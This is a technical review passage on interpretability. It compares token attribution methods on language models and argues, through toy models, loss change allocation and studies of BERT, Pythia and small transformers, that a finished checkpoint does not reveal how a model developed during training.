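How credit is divided between values and attention is partly a convention, because a contribution is a weight multiplied by a value, and removing either factor removes the whole contribution. Jantsch and colleagues varied the division and found that their scores for input tokens were most faithful when the paths that carry content received 50 to 70 per cent of the credit. For heads and neurons, the best share was about 20 per cent. They chose an even split as a compromise, so LTP's scores don't measure how much of a token's influence came from redirecting attention.

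### How the methods compare

Jantsch and colleagues compared nine attribution methods and a random ranking on the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, a decoder. They measured the probability of the correct answer with the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens set to zero, and again with those of all the other tokens set to zero. The table, which leaves out two simpler gradient methods, shows the second probability minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher is better:

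| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass, like DecompX, is a decomposition method that keeps the attention weights fixed. LTP did best on all three datasets, although its own developers ran the comparison. More surprisingly, among the older methods, average raw attention beat IG every time, and rollout did worse than a random ranking on factual statements. The BOS token can't be the direct cause of rollout's poor result, because that test left special tokens in place. Rollout's bias towards other early words is a more likely explanation.

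These results differ from Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's tests on encoders, where IG beat raw attention on all five datasets. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of removing tokens, so the type of model may not explain the difference. Jantsch and colleagues did not test attention flow, so its performance on large decoders remains unclear.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an earlier faithfulness test. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores did better than IG, but they kept 80 words on average while IG kept 18. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

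With that correction, they compared methods on five datasets with two decoders, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. The table gives the averages for each decoder, and higher is better in both tests:

| Method | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.43 and 0.37 | 0.78 and 0.50 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.49 and 0.46 | 0.77 and 0.51 |
| IG | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.86 and 0.50 |

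Attention and IG perform almost equally well in the first test. In the second, IG is clearly better than random scores on only one of the two decoders, and attention does so on neither. Huang and Chan used 16 integration steps for IG, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so numerical error may explain part of its weakness.

They also distinguish two versions of this test. In the first, the model recomputes its attention after the words are removed. In the second, it keeps the original attention weights. If "National" matters only because it redirects attention, removing it changes the output in the first version but not in the second. Methods that freeze attention therefore suit the second version better, but Huang and Chan's main results, like most published ablation tests, come from the first.

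## Why attribution at one checkpoint does not reveal how the model developed

Suppose IG gives "key" a high score and "cabinets" a score near zero. The model might have used the subject from the start, or it might have spent part of its training matching the verb to the nearest noun. The scores cannot show which, for this reason:

1. IG and attention flow compute their scores from one checkpoint and one input. IG also needs a baseline.
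2. Different training trajectories can end at the same checkpoint, or at different checkpoints that compute the same function.
3. Trajectories that end at the same checkpoint produce the same scores, so the scores cannot determine which trajectory the model followed.

The first premise is true by definition. IG does follow a path, but only the input changes along it.

### Two runs with the same ending

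A model with two weights is enough to illustrate the argument:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. Each training step uses one example, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the step sets the active input's weight to the example's label.

Run A trains on (0, 1) with label 1, then (1, 0) with label 1, then (0, 1) with label 0. Run B trains on (1, 0) with label 1, and then twice on (0, 1) with label 0. The model is linear, so for the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the IG scores equal the weights:

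| After step | Run A: weights and IG scores | Run B: weights and IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Run A relied entirely on x₂ at first, while run B never used it. If x₁ stands for the subject and x₂ for the nearest noun, run A resembles the small Pythia models that Michaelov and Arnett studied. The final scores of (1, 0) are correct for both runs, because neither finished model uses x₂.

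The two final models are identical, so ablation, patching and every other test of the finished model would also be unable to distinguish the runs. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about ablating attention heads. Removing a head from the final model can show that an ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability arose because the head formed.

Large networks almost never reach exactly the same parameters twice by chance, but someone can deliberately construct a different training run that reaches nearly the same ones. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied developers who must remove the influence of someone's data from a model. Some methods count this as done if the parameters are close to those of a model trained without the data. But a training step uses only the average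 gradient of a small batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. A developer can therefore leave the model unchanged and, by swapping batches, show that almost the same parameters could have been reached without the disputed data.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It means that even a complete sequence of checkpoints does not determine which data produced it. However, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work that found exact forging unrealistic in practice, because small rounding errors grow during training.

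Two models that compute the same function get the same integrated gradients attributions for the same input and baseline, even if their parameters differ. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function.

### What IG discards and attention flow keeps

Training can leave traces in the parameters that don't affect the function the model computes. Because of implementation invariance, these traces don't affect IG's token scores either. For example, the model G = abx multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. It computes the same function with weights of (1, 1) as with (2, 0.5), and IG gives an input of 1 a score of 1 in both cases.

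The weights themselves can contain a trace of the initialisation. Suppose training reduces the loss L = (1 − ab)²/2 by gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Then a changes at the rate (1 − ab)b and b at the rate (1 − ab)a, so the rate of change of a² − b² is

2a(1 − ab)b − 2b(1 − ab)a = 0

The value of a² − b² at the end is therefore the same as at the start. It is 0 for (1, 1) and 3.75 for (2, 0.5), so a run that ended at (2, 0.5) cannot have started with equal weights. Equal starting weights can be ruled out from the final weights, but not from the IG score alone. Even when the final weights are known, the starting point could be anywhere on a curve.

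Transformers have similar conserved quantities. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, describe all of them for a single attention layer under gradient flow. Real training preserves them only roughly. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that steps of finite size break exact conservation, and *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that the error grows with the learning rate. To track these quantities in a six-layer language model, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) turned off dropout and gradient clipping, which might have disturbed them. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, would make a² − b² shrink exponentially in the toy model.

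Attention flow uses the attention weights inside the model, so unlike IG it can give different scores to two models that compute the same function. For example, a layer might have one head that attends only to "key" and another that attends only to "cabinets" but has an output matrix of zeros. Averaging the two heads gives each noun a weight of 0.5, although only the head on "key" affects the prediction.

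The inactive head might be left over from a period when the model followed the nearest noun, or it might attend to "cabinets" by accident and never have been useful. Attention flow gives the same scores in both cases, and would give them even if the head were still active, because it does not use the output matrix.

Attention flow also does not capture the conserved quantities. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves their dot products, and therefore all the attention weights, unchanged. But it changes the balance between the query and key matrices, which preserves information about the initialisation.

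### Following the parameters through training

A method that is meant to describe training has to take the trajectory as its input. Loss Change Allocation (LCA) does this. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the total change in the loss among the model's parameters:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σᵢ ∫ (∂L/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ

The integral follows the parameters' path from initialisation, θ₀, to the end of training, θ_T. It has the same form as IG, with the loss in place of the output, the parameters in place of the input, and the training trajectory in place of the straight line. The parameters' shares add up to the change in loss for the same reason that IG satisfies completeness. A parameter with a negative share helped lower the loss, and one with a positive share raised it.

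The loss from the previous example, L = (1 − ab)²/2, shows why the path matters. As the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), the loss falls from 0.281 to 0. If a moves first, b is still 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.125. Then b moves and removes the rest. The table shows how much of the fall each weight gets credit for:

| Path | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a moves first, then b | 0.156 | 0.125 |
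| b moves first, then a | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Both move together | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 0, so it would take the last path. A researcher could produce the other two by freezing one weight at a time. All three paths start and end at the same points, so the initial and final checkpoints together would not be enough to determine the credit.

Training moved the parameters along one particular path. IG scores also depend on a path, but that path is a convention, because the input never moved from the baseline to its real value.

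LCA has to follow that path closely. In the toy example, estimating the credit from the gradient at the starting point alone gives each weight 0.188, which is a third too much. Lan and colleagues combine the gradients at the start, middle and end of each training step, counting the middle one four times as much as each of the others. Applying this method to the whole diagonal path gives the correct 0.141. For a ResNet image classifier trained by gradient descent with momentum, using only the starting gradients overestimated the total fall in loss by about 1,190 per cent, while the combined gradients had an error of 0.03 per cent.

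In that ResNet, only 50.7 per cent of the parameters helped lower the loss in an average step. Over all of training, the network's first and last layers raised the loss, consistently across ten runs. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind changes in the other layers. Reducing that layer's momentum, so that its updates relied less on old gradients, made it help lower the loss. Freezing it at its random initial values also lowered the final training loss.

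Freezing the first layer brought no such improvement, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. So a layer's LCA score does not predict what would happen if that layer stopped learning. LCA measures how much each parameter's movement changed the loss in the actual run. Finding out what would have happened otherwise requires an intervention, such as freezing the layer.

LCA is also slow, since it needs gradients over the entire training set at every step, and the 2019 experiments used only small image classifiers. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) adapts it to language models. Its method, POLCA, works between saved checkpoints. It splits the change in loss on each example among directions in parameter space, chosen because the loss curves sharply along them.

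One test of POLCA used a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping them by POLCA also identified the skill of carrying a digit. A single example can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, and the example's total loss can hide this.

### Path integrals over parameters in 2026

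Recent work integrates over parameters for several purposes, and only some of it describes training. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) examines why language models forget an old task while learning a new one. The researchers trained small models to classify film reviews and then news topics. The optimiser, Adam, bases each update partly on the current gradient and partly on momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. The researchers measured how the current gradient and momentum each affected the total probability the model gave to the old task's answers.

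In all 13 runs analysed this way, momentum reduced that probability overall, while the current gradient helped preserve it. In one run, momentum contributed 11.2 to the loss measuring this kind of forgetting, the current gradient contributed −2.7, and the loss actually rose by 10.5. These contributions can be misleading because they use only the slope at the start of each update. In another run, they add up to a fall of 0.46, although the loss rose by 0.14. Ruscio and colleagues therefore also integrated along the full length of selected updates, a principle they credit to IG.

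In one experiment, changing the stored momentum without changing the parameters affected how much of the old task the model retained. Two checkpoints with identical parameters can therefore develop differently even on the same data. A checkpoint that stores only the parameters lacks part of what determines the next training step, and it has no record of earlier steps.

Other methods compare two networks without following the training between them. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that just reproduces its input image with one that removes a defect such as noise. It averages gradients at 50 points on the straight line between their parameters to find the filters that matter most for removing the defect. In the toy example, a straight line gives a and b 0.141 each, whichever path training took. The method is therefore suitable for locating a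 difference between two networks, but not for explaining how the difference arose.

*Matryoshka attribution* also mixes the parameters of two checkpoints and learns which differences between them account for a change in behaviour. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses IG to estimate each parameter's importance when fine-tuning a large model. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) integrates along a path from the real model to the model that a changed training set would have produced. This measures the influence of training data, but the path runs through hypothetical models rather than the stages of one training run.

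### Saphra's case against studying only finished models

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra recalls that Europeans once saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a generous host. Biologists realized the bird was being tricked once they considered how cuckoos had evolved. Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished model can make a similar mistake, because a structure inside it may suggest a pleasing explanation that the model's training history would contradict.

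She borrows four possibilities from evolutionary biology:

| Kind of structure | Biological example | What its history would show |
|---|---|---|
| Vestigial | The human tailbone | It had a function earlier and lost it |
| Dependent | A complex eye, which requires light sensing first | It could form only after something else |
| Competing | Weak eyesight in an animal with a strong sense of smell | One ability held back another |
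| Side effect | Junk DNA | It appeared during development without being useful |

Vestigial structures and side effects can look the same in a finished model because neither does anything useful there. The inactive head on "cabinets" could be either. A dependent structure may have needed something to form that disappeared by the end of training, and an attribution method cannot score what is no longer in the model.

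Checkpoints can help rule out an explanation, as they did in Saphra's own work. Her team trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models fell into distinct clusters. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in different regions of the loss surface, but one cluster might instead have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

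Saphra also thinks that experiments on the final model are not enough. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, she gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the model, rather than handle French specifically. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should tend to appear together during training, so researchers can also check whether they do.

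This is a good practical argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the argument about trajectories does. Researchers need information about training to explain how a structure arose, but not to explain what the finished model relies on, because the model's parameters already determine how it responds to every input and intervention. Training history can help researchers choose between explanations of the finished model when experiments are inconclusive, but it cannot change which explanation is correct.

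### What a finished model can still reveal

Many questions, such as which word caused an error, can be answered without knowing how the model was trained. Saphra accepts in an essay that researchers can make simple claims from a finished model, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, and adds that causal claims require interventions, not just watching training. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, grant that explaining individual outputs helps companies with product assurance and compliance. But they consider it limited as science, because an account of the training process could apply to every model that the process produces.

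A more serious objection is that a finished model may contain evidence of its training history, even if that history cannot be fully worked out from the model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on six similar datasets, one after another, each about different people with made-up names. In the final model, the average activations for the six datasets lay roughly along a line, in the order of training. From the model's activations, a simple classifier could identify whether a name came from the first or the last dataset with about 90 per cent accuracy, even for names left out of the classifier's training.

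The trace was also hard to erase. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the classifier was still right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single checkpoint can therefore contain some information about training.

But Krasheninnikov and colleagues could find the right direction in the activations only because they knew the order of the datasets. The meaning of the direction is also uncertain, because training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 moved that dataset further towards the "recent" end. A dataset's position therefore reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. To calibrate attribution scores in the same way, a researcher would have to compare the scores of many models with known histories before treating any pattern as evidence for one history over another.

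Knowing how developers trained a model also narrows its possible histories. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found that networks with different architectures, optimisers and initialisations pass through a similar, quite restricted set of predictions during training. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the simplicity of the task causes this.

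Language models show regularities too. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes work on Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order from different initial parameters. Their predictions first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. The last stage was clearest in the larger models. Trott found similar patterns in how models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him".

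Someone who knows the training recipe can make a reasonable guess about a model's past. Suppose nine in ten runs of a recipe go through a stage of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. A new model from that recipe has a 90 per cent chance of having gone through it too. If IG gives the same final scores whether or not a run went through that stage, running IG leaves the estimate at 90 per cent. The estimate comes entirely from earlier runs that someone observed during training.

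Similar predictions can also come from different internal mechanisms. Yao and colleagues found that in Pythia-1b, a different attention head took over verb agreement long after the model had learned it. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across random seeds, but that some runs differ substantially.

If the recipe includes the initial parameters, the exact order of the data and the training code, it determines the whole trajectory, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Thudi and colleagues describe training logs that record checkpoints and the data used between them, so that an outsider can repeat a step and check that it leads to roughly the same parameters. A researcher with such a log can study the trajectory directly instead of inferring it from attribution scores.

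## Experiments in which training history changes the interpretation

A model's final parameters do not determine how it developed, but that alone doesn't show that researchers who study only finished models draw wrong conclusions in practice. Better evidence comes from experiments in which following or altering a training run changed what researchers concluded about the model.

None of these studies tested whether token scores from IG or attention flow would have led to a different conclusion. Yao and colleagues came closest, using IG with eight steps to check their ranking of neurons in the finished Pythia-1b. IG agreed with their main method on 44 of the top 50 neurons.

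In some of these experiments, the finished model no longer contains the relevant fact, so no method applied to that model could recover it. In others, the fact is still there, but scoring heads, neurons or features one at a time misses it, and a better test of the same checkpoint would find it.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Some attention heads in BERT specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as linking adjectives to their nouns or verbs to their objects. Researchers had found this pattern in fully trained models, and knew that removing specialised heads did more damage than removing others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs the pattern to learn grammar.

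Chen and colleagues measured it using a dependency parse, which assigns each word a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests". For each head, they predicted that a word's parent is the word with the largest attention weight to or from it. They then picked the best head for each type of grammatical relation. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent is predicted correctly, which they computed on 1,000 newspaper articles.

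In three BERT training runs with different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose abruptly on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should give a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence with "himself". Guessing would score 0.50.

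Accuracy can appear to jump just because each answer counts as right or wrong, so Chen and colleagues also tracked the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. Both still rose abruptly.

But the order of the two jumps doesn't prove that the first caused the second. To test whether it did, Chen and colleagues changed the training.

### Suppressing and promoting the pattern

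They added a term to BERT's usual loss for filling in masked words:

L = L(masked words) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the pattern, while a negative λ promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds. A lower loss and a higher BLiMP score are better:

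| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented both the jump in UAS and the jump in grammatical ability that normally follows it. When a shorter intervention changed when the UAS jump happened, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar.

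"Necessary" is too strong a word for the BLiMP averages. The suppressed models scored 0.67 and later 0.62, well below normal but above guessing, and the paper acknowledges that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Using three seeds also leaves a lot of uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.05 at step 300,000 for both the normal and the suppressed models.

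The penalty may also do more than suppress syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could affect some related factor. Penalising attention between unlinked words that are equally close would help separate the effects of syntax and proximity.

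The benefit of brief suppression is more surprising. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, UAS jumped earlier and by more than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly better than normal, at 1.75 instead of 1.77. They had chosen 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so the comparison somewhat favours it. The gain had disappeared by step 300,000, but the briefly suppressed models still differed more from normal models in their predictions than normal runs with different seeds differed from each other.

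They explain this as competition between syntactic attention and another way of predicting words. When syntactic attention was permanently suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than in normal runs. These models first improved at predicting words from long stretches of text, which suggests that they were using distant context. A short period of suppression may let a model learn some of this other method before syntactic attention takes over.

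Models performed worst when the penalty ended during the change at around step 6,000. When the penalty lasted much longer, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

### What the finished BERT could not show

No attribution on the finished BERT could have revealed either result, because both are comparisons between training runs. Attribution might show that the model uses a syntactic head, but it cannot show how well the model would have learned grammar if such heads had never formed, or how a run with 3,000 steps of suppression would have turned out.

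Ablating the heads at the end of training doesn't answer these questions either. A model might come to depend on a head it didn't need for learning grammar, or stop using one it did need, which would leave that head vestigial in Saphra's sense.

Comparing many finished models would have been misleading. Across 25 versions of BERT trained from different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and either BLiMP or the loss, plausibly because all 25 had already acquired enough syntactic attention that the remaining differences didn't matter. In their own runs that promoted syntactic attention, grammatical ability began to rise before UAS had levelled off, which supports this explanation.

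This is a limit of looking at one checkpoint. More checkpoints from a normal run would have shown that syntactic attention formed before grammatical ability, but showing that the ability depended on it required a run in which syntactic attention didn't form.

Experiments of this kind are still rare. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that controlled how selectively neurons responded to particular classes during training. A follow-up found that this selectivity was needed only early on. Other researchers altered the transformer's architecture to test whether a certain type of attention head caused an early jump in learning. Barez and colleagues' survey now has a separate section on causal interventions in how mechanisms form.

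### Features with a long history

A component's history may also help predict how much the finished model relies on it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, at four layers of each model. They matched features between checkpoints if the features' activations on 20,000 token positions had a correlation of at least 0.5.

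A feature counted as persistent if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. Most had appeared by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

Stecher and colleagues removed all the persistent features from the finished model at once and measured the increase in loss. They compared this with removing a similar number of features that had the same rank in a hierarchy but lacked the long history. A feature ranks high if it is active on the tokens that activate many narrower features. A third group came from the bottom of the hierarchy and matched the persistent features in how often they were active. The table shows the increase in loss in nats, the usual unit for a language model's loss, with 95 per cent intervals:

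| Features removed together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same rank, no long history | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom rank, equally active | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap, so the evidence that history matters is weak. In Pythia-410M, the difference is clear, but history may not be its only cause, because Stecher and colleagues did not match the second group for how often its features were active. They did match the bottom-ranked group in this way, and removing it hurt the model more than removing the second group, so frequency may matter more than rank.

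A long history doesn't guarantee that a feature matters, either. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 persistent features were hard to interpret, and many of them responded to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing these 19 increased the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which responded to things like word endings and connectives such as "however", increased it by only 0.001. Almost none of the measured increase remains without the first group, although Stecher and colleagues say their result holds without it.

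They also report that ablating one feature at a time does not reveal the difference. In that test, features of high, middle and low rank had statistically indistinguishable effects. The test compared ranks and did not directly compare persistent features with those that lacked a long history, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

The joint ablation used the finished model, so its result describes a single checkpoint. Anyone who chose the same 51 features could have found it without knowing their history. But the finished Pythia-160M has 2,408 active features, which form about 10¹⁰⁶ possible groups of 51, and training history helped Stecher and colleagues choose one to test. The main limitation here therefore comes from scoring components one at a time, and checkpoints are a useful way around it.

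They interpret a further experiment as showing that most of a persistent feature's importance comes from later training. For each persistent feature, they replaced the direction it adds to the residual stream with its direction at step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, more than removing the features did. But adding a vector in an outdated direction could raise the loss more than adding nothing, so the increase may not measure what later training contributed.

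One of their observations could not have been made from the final checkpoint alone. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss on held-out text kept improving. However, the autoencoder reconstructs this layer very badly after the change, so the 39 features may capture little of what the layer still does.

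### Learning from context that fades

Language models can often work out a new task from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. In Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks gained this ability during training and then lost it. Each input contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the model to label.

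In training, the third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label. The model could therefore read the answer from the examples or memorise it. To find out which it did, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels in the test. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25. The test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X. An answer of 25 comes from the examples, and 24 comes from memory.

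The models first learned to answer from the examples, and later switched to memory. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs. With the later strategy, the models still used the examples to find the memorised label and copy it, regardless of which character it was next to.

The finished two-layer model needs both layers, even though a one-layer model can learn this final strategy. Cutting the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

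Training history offers an explanation. At first, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, which let the second layer find the matching character's label and copy it. First-layer heads later switched to attending to their own position, while the second layer hardly changed. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the final second layer with first layers from earlier checkpoints. At each stage after the circuit had formed, the combined model behaved as the original model had at that stage.

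The second-layer heads are induction heads, which normally find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A researcher who recognised them in the finished model might conclude that the model learns from context. Swapping the labels would be enough to correct this mistake, but explaining why the final strategy uses two layers requires earlier checkpoints.

Singh and colleagues also found that the model's ability to learn from context did not fade when the third character was an exact copy of one of the examples, instead of another drawing of the same character.

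Other tasks produce the opposite order. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) also found that in-context learning of handwritten characters gave way to memory, but on sine-curve fitting, in-context learning became dominant only late in training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points to grokking, in which a model first memorises sums and later learns a general method.

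*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that models trained on a moderate range of tasks came close to a general solution early on, then began to memorise and did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Models trained on few tasks memorised immediately, while those trained on many often kept generalising. A model that memorises at the end of training may therefore have memorised from the start, or it may have lost a more general method.

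### Circuits that change while the behaviour stays

A model can also keep an ability while changing the components that produce it. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in Pythia-1b and two models of similar size, OLMo and OLMoE, at up to ten checkpoints each. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token it should copy was at least 50 times its typical attention to other tokens.

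All three models had induction heads early in training. But of the heads that counted as induction heads either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third counted at both points. In OLMo, the set changed only because more heads became induction heads later. In the other two models, some strong early heads also stopped showing the induction pattern.

Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern and measured accuracy at copying from random sequences. In Pythia-1b, removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks, did not lower it. Their early contribution is absent from the finished model, so finding it requires an earlier checkpoint.

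In OLMoE, by contrast, removing the former induction heads at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 4 points. One of these heads now attended to earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in the same process, and removing it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A head that had never shown the induction pattern also attended to these earlier copies, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The attention score didn't identify either head, but ablating them in the finished model showed that they mattered, so earlier checkpoints aren't needed to overcome this limit of the score.

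Xu had only one training run of each model, and final accuracy on the copying task was about 4 to 5 per cent. Random ablations could therefore look important by chance, so Xu compared each final result with the result of removing random heads from the same layers.

Yao and colleagues' study of verb agreement covers more runs. They tested each head by replacing its activity, first with its average and then with its activity from the opposite sentence, and scored it by the lower of the two results. In Pythia-1b, the leading head at step 2,000 scored 49 per cent, but it scored 4 per cent at the end of training, when another head scored 67 per cent. The number of neurons at the subject needed to produce half the effect fell from about 555 to 31.

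They also followed ten runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds. The leading head changed in six of them, and no run kept the same top three heads from step 2,000 to the end. Most of the neurons were more stable. In a typical run, most of the neurons that mattered late in training belonged to a larger set that had mattered earlier.

Two runs were exceptions. In both, the training loss spiked, and almost none of the neurons in the set at step 50,000 were still in it at the end. One of these runs also lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. In the other, the spike came around step 83,000 and the ability did not decline. At step 50,000, about 12 neurons at the subject had been enough to produce half of the effect. By the end it took about 30, and none of the original 12 were among them. Attribution on the final checkpoint could identify the 30 neurons, but it would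 not show that the model had once used a different set.

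## Repeating attribution over the course of training

The simplest way to follow a model's development is to run the same attribution method on many checkpoints and compare the scores. In the toy example with two weights, this would distinguish run A, which relied on x₂ for a while, from run B, which never did. It wouldn't show that run A stopped relying on x₂ because a later training example had a different label, since the scores contain no information about the training data.

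By computing attributions at a series of checkpoints, we can find the two checkpoints between which a real model changed what it relies on. This works only if scores from different checkpoints are comparable, which they often aren't.

### Explanation drift

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, treats token scores as a time series. The method scores the tokens of a fixed set of probe texts after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. It takes the absolute values and divides them by their sum, so that the scores for each text add up to 1. The explanation drift of a text x at epoch t is

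dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(Eₜ(x), Eₜ₋₁(x))

where E stands for the rescaled scores and ρ is their rank correlation. Drift is 0 if the ranking of the tokens stays the same and about 1 if the new ranking is unrelated to the old one. Dₜ is the average over all the probe texts. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than a threshold. Dhayalkar sets the threshold at the median drift of the run.

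Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify film reviews and to judge whether a sentence answers a question. He trained for five epochs per run, repeated the training with three random seeds, and used the same 500 probe texts throughout. The definition allows IG, but he used gradient times input, which fails under saturation. The results are therefore not direct evidence about IG.

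The stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attributions settle early, but the rule almost guarantees this result in a five-epoch run. Such a run has four drifts, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median, which is the rule's threshold, is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average at epoch 2, (D₂ + D₃)/2, is above the threshold, and the average at epoch 3 is exactly equal to it. The rule therefore gives epoch 3 whether drift falls from 0.50 to 0.05 or only from 0.50 to 0.47. In a nine-epoch run with steadily falling drift, it would give epoch 5.

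Low drift doesn't mean the ranking has stopped changing either. Suppose a text has five tokens, and "key" climbs one place in each of four successive epochs, from last to first. Each step has a drift of only 0.1, but the first and last rankings have a correlation of 0, a drift of 1. Comparing every epoch with the final one as well would reveal the cumulative change.

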